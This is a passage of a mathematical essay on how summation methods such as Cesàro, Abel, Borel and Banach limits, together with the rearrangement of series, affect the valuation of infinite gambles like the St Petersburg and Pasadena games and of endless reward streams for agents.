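The series 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … can be given a consistent finite value. If that value is s, removing the first term leaves 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which is twice the original series. So s = 1 + 2s, and s = −1. Euler obtained the same value by substituting x = 2 into 1/(1 − x), the formula for 1 + x + x² + x³ + ….

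A coin game with these contributions pays 2 units if the coin first lands heads on toss 1, 8 on toss 2, 32 on toss 3 and so on. The player always wins at least 2 units. But an agent that valued the game at −1 would prefer not to play, which is worth 0, and would pay up to 1 unit to avoid playing. The value −1 is consistent with linearity and stability but violates monotonicity.

No method that is both regular and monotone can give a finite value to a divergent series of non-negative terms. If all the terms after the Nth are replaced with zeros, regularity gives the shortened series its ordinary sum, and monotonicity makes the value of the full series at least as large. Since the partial sums grow without limit, that value would have to exceed every finite number. The argument that the St Petersburg game is worth more than any finite amount has the same form, with a game that is stopped after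 N tosses in place of the shortened series.

Cesàro and Abel summation give such series the value plus infinity. In the Cesàro case, the partial sums eventually stay above any number M, so their averages eventually exceed M/2, and M can be as large as one likes. In the Abel case, the total of the first several terms exceeds M if enough terms are included. As x rises to 1, the weighted total of those terms approaches their full total, and the remaining terms can only add to it. If the terms grow so fast that the weighted series diverges at some x below 1, it is already infinite there. Volkov's *Regular summation methods* calls a regular method completely regular if it gives plus infinity to every series that diverges to plus infinity, and likewise for minus infinity.

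Under these methods, the St Petersburg game therefore still has infinite value. The same game with an extra unit added to every prize also has infinite value, so the agent still cannot rank the better game higher by comparing values.

### The three games

The series for the Pasadena and Altadena games already converge when summed in the order of the tosses, so both methods leave their values at 0.69 and 1.69.

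Cesàro and Abel summation both assign a value of 1/2 to Baker's alternating St Petersburg game, whose expected-value series diverges. An agent using either method would pay up to half a unit to play and would need to receive at least half a unit to take the other side. Adding one unit to every outcome adds contributions of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1, so the new game is worth 1.5. An agent that accepts the order of the tosses as the order of summation can therefore make sensible comparisons for this game.

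A small change to the Pasadena game shows that this does not always work, even when the partial sums stay within narrow limits. Keep the sizes of the payoffs, 2ⁿ/n, but switch between gains and losses only at tosses 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The contributions are then

1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 − …

Each run of gains or losses totals about 0.7 in absolute value, so the partial sums swing between about 0.2 and 0.9 forever, with each swing taking twice as many tosses as the last. The nth contribution is always 1/n or −1/n, so by Littlewood's theorem the series would converge if it had an Abel sum. It does not converge, so it has no Abel sum and therefore no Cesàro sum of any order.

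Methods based on Banach limits extend summation further. They are regular, linear, stable and monotone, and they give a value to every series whose partial sums stay bounded. But they disagree with one another, and for the altered Pasadena game, different Banach limits give every value between the lower and upper limits of its swings. The proof that Banach limits exist also relies on a form of the axiom of choice and does not construct any particular one, so an agent could not simply adopt one and calculate with it.

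### The universal agent

These methods all limit how fast the terms of a series can grow. For first-order Cesàro summation, let σₙ be the average of the first n partial sums. The nth partial sum is then nσₙ − (n − 1)σₙ₋₁. If the averages converge, σₙ and σₙ₋₁ approach the same number, so the nth partial sum divided by n goes to zero, and so does the nth term divided by n. For order k, Cais gives the corresponding condition that the nth term divided by nᵏ must go to zero. So 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has no first-order sum, and 1! − 2! + 3! − 4! + … has no Cesàro sum of any order.

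Abel summation requires the weighted series to converge for every x below 1, so the original terms must eventually be smaller than cⁿ for every c above 1, even 1.01. Borel summation allows any exponential growth, but even its extended form requires the power series in the bracket to converge for some u above zero, so the nth term can be at most about n! times an exponential.

The universal agent breaks all these limits if its utility is computably unbounded. By the strengthened form of de Blanc's proof, if the agent lists its hypotheses by program number, then for any computable function g that never decreases, the contribution at position i is larger than g(i) in size for infinitely many i. Different choices of g rule out the methods in turn:

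- With g(i) = iᵏ, the contributions grow too fast for Cesàro summation of order k. Since k can be any whole number, no order works. Zeta methods fail too, because dividing by iˢ does not make the series converge for any s.
- With g(i) = 2ⁱ, infinitely many weighted contributions are larger than 1 in size at x = 1/2, so the weighted series diverges and there is no Abel sum.
- With g(i) = (i!)², dividing by i! still leaves terms larger than i! × uⁱ in the Borel bracket. For any u above zero these grow without limit, so even the extended method fails. Euler's method fails as well, because Borel summation gives a value to every series that Euler's method can sum.

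Averaging fails badly. Suppose the contribution at position i = 1,000 is one of those that exceed 2ⁱ in size. It alone moves the average of the first 1,000 partial sums by more than 10²⁹⁸, and infinitely many later contributions move later averages by even more.

These methods can fail even when the terms don't grow faster than every computable function. For the agent whose utility rises with the number of happy lives, the program that simulates m↑↑↑m lives appears in the list no later than position Cm(log m)², for some constant C. Its contribution is m↑↑↑m divided by a number of similar size to that bound. For large m, this contribution is far greater than the square of the factorial of the program's position, so Abel and Borel summation fail for this agent, and showing this doesn't require Busy Beaver numbers.

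Another method of the same kind would not help the universal agent. Suppose a method multiplies the nth contribution by a positive weight, requires the weighted series to converge, and then lets the weights rise to 1. Suppose also that a program can compute the weights for at least one stage. Let g(n) be the largest reciprocal among the first n weights at that stage. Since g is computable and never decreases, infinitely many contributions exceed it. Each of those is larger than 1 in size after weighting, so the weighted series diverges.

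This argument does not cover methods such as Cesàro's, whose averages are always finite because each uses only finitely many terms. But the terms can be recovered from the averages, in Cesàro's case with the formula nσₙ − (n − 1)σₙ₋₁. If the weights are computable and the last weight in each average is not zero, the averages can converge only if the terms stay below a constant times some computable function. The universal agent's contributions exceed every such bound, so these methods cannot sum them.

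Uncomputable weights might shrink fast enough for the weighted series to converge, and AIXI is itself uncomputable, so that need not rule them out. But the weighted sum would also have to approach a finite limit as the weights rose to 1, and neither the universal prior nor the utility function guarantees that.

If utility is bounded below, the ordinary sum and the Cesàro averages both go to plus infinity for every policy. An agent could instead apply the method to the difference between two actions, but these methods still cannot rank the left and right buttons, because that difference has both positive and negative terms that also outgrow every computable function.

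## How reordering changes the sum

Cesàro and Abel summation both work on a list, so an agent that uses them must first order its hypotheses. The order can change the sum even when the series converges without a special method. The contributions of the Pasadena game sum to 0.69 in the order of the tosses, but they can be reordered to sum to any real number. Bernhard Riemann's nineteenth-century proof of this shows how to construct an order that gives a chosen sum.

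### Riemann's procedure

Start with any conditionally convergent series and choose a target. Separate the positive terms from the negative ones, keeping each group in its original order. Add positive terms until the total is above the target, then negative terms until it is below, then positive terms again, and so on. With a target of 0, the Pasadena contributions give these first ten steps:

| Step | Term added | Running total |
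|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | −1/2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | −1/4 | 0.250 |
| 4 | −1/6 | 0.083 |
| 5 | −1/8 | −0.042 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 0.292 |
| 7 | −1/10 | 0.192 |
| 8 | −1/12 | 0.108 |
| 9 | −1/14 | 0.037 |
| 10 | −1/16 | −0.026 |

The procedure can always continue because the positive terms have an infinite total and so do the negative ones. However many terms it has used, the rest can still bring the total back across the target. Each crossing uses at least one term, so every term is eventually included. After the first crossing, the total's distance from the target is at most the size of the term that made the latest crossing. These terms shrink to zero because the original series converges, so the new series converges to the target.

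Higher targets need many more positive terms. *Series and Convergence*, a page of worked examples, applies the procedure to a target of 2. The first eight positive terms, from 1 to 1/15, bring the total to 2.02. After the single negative term −1/2, the total needs thirteen more positive terms, up to 1/41, to pass 2 again.

Reordering can also make the sum diverge if the target changes along the way. If the target rises by 1 after every crossing, the running total goes to infinity. If the procedure alternates between going above 1 and going below −1, the running total never converges.

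The proof uses the convergence of the original series only to show that its terms shrink to zero and that its positive and negative terms each have an infinite total. It therefore also works for the altered Pasadena game, which switches between gains and losses only at tosses 2, 4, 8 and so on. That game has no Cesàro or Abel sum in the order of the tosses, but its contributions can be reordered to sum to any chosen number.

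The problem also arises without probabilities. *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle* (2013) applies Riemann's theorem to an act whose results are fully predictable. If the act will produce infinitely many benefits and harms with values 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, their total value depends on the order in which one adds them.

### Orders with fixed proportions

In the table above, four losses follow each gain, forever. Any order that repeats p gains followed by q losses has an exact sum. Riddle derives it in *Rearranging the Alternating Harmonic Series* by comparing the terms with logarithms. For large m, the sum H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m is close to ln m plus a constant of about 0.577, with an error that shrinks to zero as m grows.

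After m rounds, the total includes the first mp gains, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, which add up to H(2mp) − ½H(mp). It also includes the first mq losses, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …, which add up to ½H(mq). Subtracting the losses from the gains cancels the constant 0.577 and leaves

ln(2mp) − ½ ln(mp) − ½ ln(mq) = ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q)

The number of rounds cancels, so this is the sum of the rearranged series. Taking one gain for every two losses gives a sum of 0.35, half the value in the order of the tosses. Taking one gain for every four losses gives 0. With one gain for every 36 losses, the sum is −1.10, so an agent that used that order would pay to avoid the game.

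The LessWrong post *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* raises the same problem for an agent's expected utility. Its example is the Pasadena game with the signs reversed, which sums to −0.69 in the usual order and to 0 if four gains follow each loss. The post comments that "there's no obvious order to add it".

Raising the value by one unit means multiplying the ratio of gains to losses by e², or about 7.4. To get within 0.00001 of 10, Riddle's calculation uses more than 121 million gains for each loss. This order still includes every loss, but puts the losses further down the list. Gains and losses are equally common in the order of the tosses because the game alternates between them. When there are infinitely many of each, their proportion depends on the order in which they are listed.

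In a talk, Cowen (2017) presents a more general result, which Alfred Pringsheim had found by 1883, that also covers orders that don't repeat in rounds. Suppose the gains and the losses each keep their original order. Then the rearranged series has a sum, possibly infinite, exactly when the share of gains among the first n terms approaches a limit α as n grows. The sum depends only on α and equals ln 2 + ½ ln(α/(1 − α)).

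This simple rule holds because the Pasadena contributions shrink like 1/n. Cowen considers other alternating series whose terms steadily shrink. If the terms shrink more slowly, as 1/√n does, orders with equal shares of gains and losses can have any sum. If they shrink faster, as 1/(n ln n) does, all orders of this kind have the same sum as long as α is strictly between 0 and 1. A game whose contributions shrink only slightly faster than Pasadena's is therefore much less sensitive to order, although Riemann's procedure can still give it any value.

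### Why a regular method cannot ignore order

No regular summation method can solve the problem by giving the Pasadena game the same value in every order. In the order of the tosses, the contributions sum to 0.69, so a regular method must give them that value. If the same contributions are reordered with one gain for every four losses, they sum to 0, so the method must give them the value 0.

The argument uses only regularity, so it covers Cesàro, Abel and Borel summation as well as Banach limits. A stronger method would not help, because it would keep the conflicting values and add more. To ignore order, an agent must give up the ordinary sums of conditionally convergent series. It could keep the sums of absolutely convergent series, but linear rules that ignore order have problems even without regularity.

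Reordering a series can leave it without a value under many regular methods. Some of these methods, including Cesàro and Abel summation, take the limit of weighted combinations of the partial sums, with weights fixed in advance. Robertson proved in *On Rearrangements of Infinite Series* that, for any regular method of this form, any conditionally convergent series can be reordered so that its partial sums stay bounded but the method gives it no value.

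Robertson builds this order in stretches. The first stretch follows the original order until the weighted combinations are close to the original sum. The next skips some terms so that the running total approaches a number more than 1 away from that sum, and continues until the weighted combinations are close to that number too. Robertson then adds the skipped terms to bring the total back, and repeats the process with longer stretches. The weighted combinations keep moving between distant values, so they have no limit. A Banach limit would still give this order a value, but Banach limits are regular, so their values also depend on the order.

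Trying different orders will not always reveal the problem, because some orders leave the sum of a particular conditionally convergent series unchanged. *Determining the Rearrangement Number* (Rodrigues, 2026) identifies the smallest number of orders needed to ensure that, for every such series, at least one of them changes the sum or makes the series diverge. This number equals the size of the smallest set of real numbers that is not "meagre", a technical notion of smallness. Blass and colleagues had already shown that it is uncountable.

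There are only countably many programs, so they can produce only countably many orders. It follows that some conditionally convergent series has the same sum in every order that a program can produce. A program can change the sum of the Pasadena series by carrying out Riemann's procedure on it, and the same holds for any conditionally convergent series of fractions that a program can list. If an agent's contributions are uncomputable, there is no guarantee that a program can change their sum by reordering them.

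### The alternating game in other orders

Cesàro and Abel summation extend the problem to divergent series. The contributions of the alternating St Petersburg game, 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, have the value 1/2 under both methods. If the agent instead lists two gains, then two losses, and so on, the series becomes

1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + …

The partial sums of 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + … repeat 1, 2, 1, 0, which average 1, so the Cesàro sum is 1. The Abel sum is also 1, because the weighted series x + x² − x³ − x⁴ + … equals x(1 + x)/(1 + x²), which approaches 1 as x approaches 1. More generally, repeating m gains and then m losses gives m/2 by either method. Repeating two gains and then one loss sends the partial sums to infinity, so both methods give plus infinity.

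By reordering its gains and losses, the agent can make the running average of the partial sums converge to any real number. The method is a version of Riemann's procedure that steers the average instead of the total. Suppose the target is 0.8. While the partial sums alternate between 1 and 0, their average moves towards 0.5. One extra gain makes them alternate between 2 and 1, and the average moves towards 1.5. The agent adds an extra gain whenever the average falls below 0.8 and an extra loss whenever it rises above 0.8. The partial sums stay between 0 and 2, so each new one changes the average by less and less, and the average converges to 0.8. For a target outside the range from 0.5 to 1.5, the agent first shifts the total by listing enough gains or losses at the start. Abel summation also gives the target value.

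### Adding hypotheses that contribute nothing

The value can change even if every gain and loss stays in its original order. Dilution inserts zeros between the terms, which happens when an agent lists hypotheses that are impossible or under which the option has utility 0. If a zero follows each loss, the series is 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 + 0 + …, with partial sums 1, 0, 0 repeating, so its Cesàro sum is 1/3. If a zero follows each gain instead, the series is 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + …, with partial sums 1, 1, 0 repeating, so its Cesàro sum is 2/3.

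The Abel sums are also 1/3 and 2/3, because the weighted series equal x/(1 + x + x²) and x(1 + x)/(1 + x + x²), which approach those values as x approaches 1 from below.

Each zero repeats the current partial sum, which then counts once more in the average. An agent can place the zeros so that the partial sums equal 1 for any share of the time, which lets it reach any value between 0 and 1. It can also place them so that the series has no value. If the gains and losses alternate in positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with zeros everywhere else, the partial sums stay at 1 or 0 for runs that keep doubling in length, and their averages swing between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. This series has no Abel sum either.

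Inserting zeros into a convergent series does not change its sum, because it only repeats partial sums. The Pasadena game keeps its value of 0.69 however many zeros the agent inserts. In the alternating game, inserting finitely many zeros does not change the Cesàro or Abel sum, because both methods are stable, but inserting infinitely many can. Two agents might therefore agree on every hypothesis with a non-zero contribution, and on the order of those hypotheses, yet value the game differently because one of them also lists impossible hypotheses.

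### Which Cesàro sums are possible

In 1954, Bagemihl and Erdös, in *Rearrangements of C1-Summable Series*, worked out how much freedom reordering gives under first-order Cesàro summation. Take any series with a Cesàro sum, and collect the Cesàro sums of all its rearrangements that have one. They proved that the result is always one of three sets:

- a single number
- all the numbers α, α ± β, α ± 2β and so on, for some α and some non-zero β
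- all the real numbers.

All three occur. (Paul Erdős returned to related questions with Haim Hanani, and Erdös and Hanani credit Mazur as well with investigating these sets.)

Reordering an absolutely convergent series never changes its Cesàro sum, but reordering a conditionally convergent series can give it any Cesàro sum. If a divergent series has a Cesàro sum and its terms shrink to zero, Riemann's procedure can reorder it to converge to any chosen number. For example, the paper's series 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 − … has a Cesàro sum of 1/2 in this order, but it can be reordered to have any ordinary sum.

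Bagemihl and Erdös also prove that reordering can make the sum any real number when the non-zero terms all exceed some fixed size and the gaps between them become negligible compared with their positions in the list. Their example is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, so the theorem covers the alternating St Petersburg game.

The more rigid cases need long runs of zeros. One of their examples has 2 and −2 in positions 4 and 5, 4 and −4 in positions 16 and 17, 32 and −32 in positions 256 and 257, and 4,096 and −4,096 in positions 65,536 and 65,537. The pattern continues, with zeros in all other positions. The Cesàro sum is 0, and no rearrangement has a different Cesàro sum.

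If a series has a Cesàro sum, its nth term must become negligible compared with n. The large terms must therefore come late in any order that has a Cesàro sum, and they are so few that long runs of zeros must separate them. During such a run, the partial sum stays the same and the average moves towards it. After many terms, the partial sum in a long run is either 0, because the large terms so far have all cancelled, or enormous. The averages cannot converge if they keep moving towards enormous numbers, so the only possible limit is 0.

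Replacing the pairs with triples (2, −3, 1, then 4, −5, 1, then 32, −33, 1 and so on) gives a series whose possible Cesàro sums are exactly the whole numbers.

A divergent series can therefore have a Cesàro sum that does not depend on order. But the first example has a Cesàro sum only because of its zeros. Without them it becomes 2 − 2 + 4 − 4 + 32 − 32 + …, which has no Cesàro sum in any order because its terms grow too fast. An agent could value an option with these contributions only if it also listed enough hypotheses that contribute nothing.

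Moving large terms further down the list might also seem to help the universal agent, whose contributions grow too fast for these methods when it lists its hypotheses by program number. But no order that a program can compute will slow them down enough. Suppose a program computes the new position π(i) of the hypothesis at position i, and let h be any computable function that never decreases. Define

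g(i) = h(the largest of π(1), π(2), …, π(i)).

This function is also computable and never decreases, so infinitely many contributions are larger in size than g at their old positions, and therefore larger than h at their new positions. Since h could be any such function, the reordered contributions still outgrow every computable function, and Cesàro, Abel and Borel summation still cannot sum them.

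### Rearrangements that do no harm

Reordering finitely many terms changes neither the sum of a convergent series nor a Cesàro or Abel sum.

Reordering infinitely many terms of a convergent series also leaves its sum unchanged if no term moves more than a fixed number of places, B. The first n terms of the new list then include every term from the first n − B positions of the old one and no term from beyond position n + B, so the old and new partial sums differ only by terms from the 2B positions around n. These terms shrink to zero as n grows, so the two sums are equal.

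*Sum-Preserving Rearrangements of Infinite Series* (Schaefer, 1981) gives the example u₂ + u₃ + u₁ + u₅ + u₆ + u₄ + …, where no term moves more than two places. Schaefer shows that a rearrangement preserves the sum even if terms move any distance later in the series, as long as none moves more than B places earlier, for some fixed B.

A rearrangement preserves the sum of every convergent series if and only if there is some number M such that, at every stage, the terms used so far form at most M unbroken blocks of the original list. R. P. Agnew found this condition in 1955, and F. W. Levi had published an equivalent one in 1946. Taking two gains for each loss in the Pasadena game violates the condition. After 3m terms, the terms used are all those up to position 2m + 1 and then every second term up to position 4m − 1. These form m separate blocks, so the number of blocks grows without limit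 as m increases.

Schaefer notes that some rearrangements preserve every convergent sum, while undoing them does not. An agent could therefore switch safely from one list to another, but switching back could change some of its values. Limiting how far terms can move in either direction avoids this problem, because the same limit applies when the rearrangement is undone.

Reordering a divergent series can change its value even when no term moves more than one place, provided infinitely many terms move. Swapping the second and third terms in every group of four turns 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … into 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + … and changes the value from 1/2 to 1. Swapping the terms in every pair instead gives −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − …, whose value is −1/2, so an agent that would have paid to play the alternating game would now pay to avoid it. The old and new partial sums keep differing because the terms do not shrink.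 If the terms of a divergent series shrink to zero, so do these differences, and moving each term by at most a fixed number of places leaves any Cesàro or Abel sum unchanged.

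## Rewards over time, where the order is given

Unlike hypotheses, rewards over time have an order that does not depend on how anyone lists them. Two standard objectives for agents that act forever, the long-run average reward and the limit of discounted reward, are Cesàro and Abel summation in another form.

### Average reward and the discounting limit

Suppose an agent is certain of its environment and receives an endless sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, whose total may be infinite. One objective is the long-run average reward, which is the limit of (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m as m grows. Another is the limit of (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) as the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, rises to 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the weights on the rewards add up to 1.

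For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average of the first n rewards approaches 1/2 as n grows. The normalised discounted reward is (1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + γ), which also approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

The link with summation methods comes from the series r₁ + (r₂ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂) + …. Its partial sums are the rewards, so its Cesàro sum is the long-run average reward. The Abel sum weights the terms by 1, γ, γ² and so on, and takes the limit as γ approaches 1 from below. Each reward rₜ appears twice in the weighted series, once multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹ and once by −γᵗ, so the weighted series equals (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …). Its limit is the second objective.

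*The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) draws on two classical theorems that connect these limits. Frobenius proved in 1880 that if the average exists, the discounted limit exists too and equals it. Hardy and Littlewood proved the converse, a Tauberian theorem, for rewards that are bounded above or below. So if rewards are bounded, either both limits exist and agree or neither exists. Without a bound, the converse can fail. For the rewards 1, −2, 3, −4, …, the discounted limit is 0, but the averages keep jumping between about 1/2 and −1/2.

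Both limits exist in the environments that reinforcement learning textbooks usually cover. A finite Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone. Under such a policy, the expected rewards approach a repeating cycle, so their long-run average exists and equals the discounted limit.

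David Blackwell proved the stronger result in 1962 that in any such process, some stationary policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. For each γ, at least one stationary policy is as good as any other policy, and there are only finitely many stationary policies. The difference between the discounted values of two of them is a ratio of polynomials in γ, which can change sign only finitely often, so their ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. An agent in this setting therefore doesn't need to know the exact discount factor if it uses one close enough to 1.

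### Rewards with no limit

Other environments don't guarantee this. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives a reward sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. These rewards are the partial sums of the alternating St Petersburg series with zeros inserted so that its terms fall at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The series with these zeros has no Cesàro or Abel sum, so neither the average reward nor the discounted reward has a limit. The average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, while the discounted reward swings only between about 0.497 and 0.503 as γ rises to 1.

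In general, the discounted reward eventually stays within the range over which the averages swing, but it may not cover that whole range. Jonsson and Voorneveld take an example from Bishop and colleagues in which the reward is 0 from step k! to step 2k! − 1, for every k, and 1 at all other steps. Just before each long run of zeros the average is close to 1, and by the end of the run it falls to about 1/2. Discounting puts a weight of about x − x² on a late run of zeros, where x is γ to the power k!. This weight is at most 1/4, so the discounted reward falls only to about 3/4.

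*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025) gives axioms for ranking streams by their long-run average wherever it exists. Extending the axioms to all bounded streams, including the doubling runs, leads to a subclass of Banach limits, which an agent could not calculate with.

Hutter's own theorem concerns a different limit, in which the discount weights stay fixed and the agent grows older. The value at step k includes only the rewards from step k onwards, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose rewards are bounded and the weights never increase. If this value has a limit as k grows, and the long-run average reward exists, then the limit equals the average.

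The average reward can have a limit when the future value does not, and vice versa. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, the future value alternates between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ), because the agent always plans about the same distance ahead. For the doubling runs, weights proportional to 1/(k ln² k) give a future value that approaches 1/2, because the planning horizon grows faster than the runs do. With intermediate weights such as 1/(k(k + 1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and the future value has a limit exactly when the average does.

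### Gains that averages ignore

Changing any finite number of rewards leaves the long-run average the same. The stream 1, 1, 1, … has an average of 1, and so does a stream of a million zeros followed by ones forever. An agent that maximizes only the average has no reason to avoid those million zeros.

Hutter describes an agent that can claim a single reward at any step k, where the reward is worth (k − 1)/k. If the agent will act for m steps, it earns the most by waiting until step m. As m grows without bound, so does the best time to claim, and in the limit the agent never claims and earns nothing. The long-run average reward cannot help, because it is 0 whether or not the agent ever claims.

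One remedy is to subtract one stream from the other, step by step, and sum the differences. Subtracting 0, 1, 1, … from 1, 1, 1, … leaves 1, 0, 0, …, which sums to 1, although each stream has an infinite total. Relative expectations apply the same idea to gambles. Blackwell's result also accounts for such gains. Without the factor 1 − γ, the discounted totals of these two streams differ by 1 for every γ, so a policy that is optimal for every γ near 1 does not forgo the first reward.

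### A stream and its delayed copy

The differences may not have an ordinary sum either. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … both have an average of 1/2, and subtracting the second from the first gives

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

Its Cesàro and Abel sums are both 1/2. The second stream is the first with a 0 put in front, so by this measure the one-step delay loses half a unit of reward.

Economists have studied such pairs for decades, treating the entries of a stream as the welfare of successive generations. Many of them want to compare endless streams without discounting, which Frank Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The best-known proposal is the overtaking criterion. In Jonsson and Voorneveld's version, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some step on, its running total is never lower. For the streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the running totals differ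 by 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The criterion ranks the first stream higher because its total is never behind and is ahead at every other step.

The overtaking criterion cannot rank the two streams if the delayed one starts with a small reward. Compare 1, 0, 1, 0, … with c, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, where c is between 0 and 1. The first stream's running total minus the second's is 1 − c, −c, 1 − c, −c, …, so neither stream stays ahead. The catching-up criterion cannot rank them either, because it allows a lasting shortfall only if the shortfall shrinks to zero, and these do not shrink.

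Jonsson and Voorneveld's own proposal, limit-discounted utilitarianism, can rank them. It discounts the differences between the two streams' rewards, adds them up, and lets the discount factor rise toward 1. If the lowest value the total keeps returning to is at least zero, the first stream is at least as good as the second. With the payment c, the discounted total is 1/(1 + γ) − c, which approaches 1/2 − c. The original stream is better if c is less than 1/2, worse if c is more than 1/2, and equally good if c is 1/2. Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that whenever overtaking or catching-up ranks one bounded stream at least as high as another, their criterion does too. However, it can turn a strict preference into indifference. Overtaking ranks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … above the same stream delayed by a step, while limit-discounting ranks them equally because both sum to 1.

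### Why a delay costs the average

Jonsson and Voorneveld derive the number 1/2 without a summation method, from three conditions on preferences. The first, the strong Pareto condition, is that a stream becomes better if at least one reward rises and none falls. The second is that adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison does not change the preference. The third, their Compensation Principle, is that if a stream has a long-run average, then delaying it by one step and putting that average in front gives an equally good stream.

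Let d be the stream of differences between two options, and let s be the stream of its running totals. Each difference is the current running total minus the previous one, so d equals s minus a copy of s delayed by one step with a 0 in front. If the running totals are bounded and have an average a, then by the Compensation Principle s is exactly as good as its delayed copy with a in front instead of 0. Replacing s with that stream leaves a, 0, 0, … as the difference. The original comparison is therefore worth the same as a single reward of a at the first step, and a is the Cesàro sum of the differences, which is defined as the average of their running totals.

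An example shows why the right compensation is the average. Suppose that a first reward of c compensates for delaying the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … by one step. Suppose also that putting the same reward in front of two streams never changes which is better, a condition economists call stationarity. Then two rewards of c compensate for a delay of two steps, so the stream c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is as good as the original. The two streams differ only in their first two entries, which add up to 2c in one and 1 in the other, so c is 1/2.

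The Compensation Principle makes sense for time because a one-step delay really changes when the agent gets each reward. It does not carry over to hypotheses. Suppose an option has the contributions 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Listing an impossible hypothesis first turns them into 0, 1, 0, 1, …, but the option is the same, so its value cannot have fallen by half a unit. An agent can therefore justify a Cesàro sum of differences over time without justifying one over its hypotheses.

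### Ord's hyperreal sums

Averaging and discounting produce either a real number or plus or minus infinity. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) offers a finer scale by assigning sums values among the hyperreal numbers, which include the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitely small ones.

A hyperreal number is a class of infinite sequences of real numbers. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they are equal at a "large" set of positions. Every set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. A choice of large sets that follows these rules is a free ultrafilter. There are many free ultrafilters, but proving that they exist requires a form of the axiom of choice.

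The value of an infinite sum is then the hyperreal that its partial sums represent. The partial sums of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls the hyperreal they represent ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + … is ω − 1. Raising one reward by 7 raises the total by exactly 7, even if the total is infinite, so finite gains always count. However, the method is not stable, since putting a zero in front of 1 + 2 + 3 + … lowers its value by ω. Ord accepts this because subtracting 1 from every entry of 1, 2, 3, … also gives the delayed stream 0, 1, 2, …, so the strong Pareto condition requires the delayed stream to be worse.

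The St Petersburg game shows how much the values depend on how the sum is set out. In the order of the tosses, its contributions are 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which gives ω. Ord instead sums over payoffs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Only payoffs of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on have a positive probability, so the contributions are 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + …. After n terms the total is the logarithm of n to base 2, rounded down, so the value of the game is ⌊log₂ ω⌋, which is infinite but smaller than any positive fraction of ω. The two sums differ only in the zeros between the 1s. Cesàro and Abel summation give plus infinity either way.

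Doubling every payoff causes a further problem. Each contribution becomes 2, but the contributions also move to the later payoffs 4, 8, 16 and so on, so the value is 2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2, slightly less than twice the original. The longer online version, *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), acknowledges that doubling a game's utilities does not cleanly make it twice as good under the theory.

Sums that oscillate can depend on the ultrafilter. The partial sums of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … are 1 at odd positions and 0 at even ones, so the sum is 1 if the odd positions form a large set and 0 if the even ones do. Ord gives the example of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, which is either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2. He prefers to call a claim about a sum determinately true only if it holds for every free ultrafilter. A set of positions is large under every free ultrafilter only if it leaves out only finitely many positions. One stream is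 therefore determinately better than another exactly when its partial sums are strictly higher from some position on. This is a strict form of the overtaking criterion, and it does not rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because their partial sums are equal at every even position.

Ord notes that the average of ω/2 + 1/2 and −ω/2 is 1/4, which is the Abel sum of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …. The same average for 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … is 1/2, also its Abel sum. If, as seems natural, half of the ultrafilters make the odd positions large and half the even ones, a suitable average over ultrafilters might reproduce Abel sums and give infinite values where needed. Ord leaves this as a suggestion because nobody has yet defined the right average.

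| Streams compared | Long-run average | Overtaking (Jonsson and Voorneveld's version) | Limit-discounting | Hyperreal sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, … | equal | first better | first better by 1 | first better by 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … | equal | first better | first better by 1/2 | first better by 1, or equal |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1/2, 1, 0, 1, … | equal | no ranking | equal | first better or worse by 1/2 |
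| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and 0, 1/2, 1/4, … | equal | first better | equal | first better by an infinitesimal |

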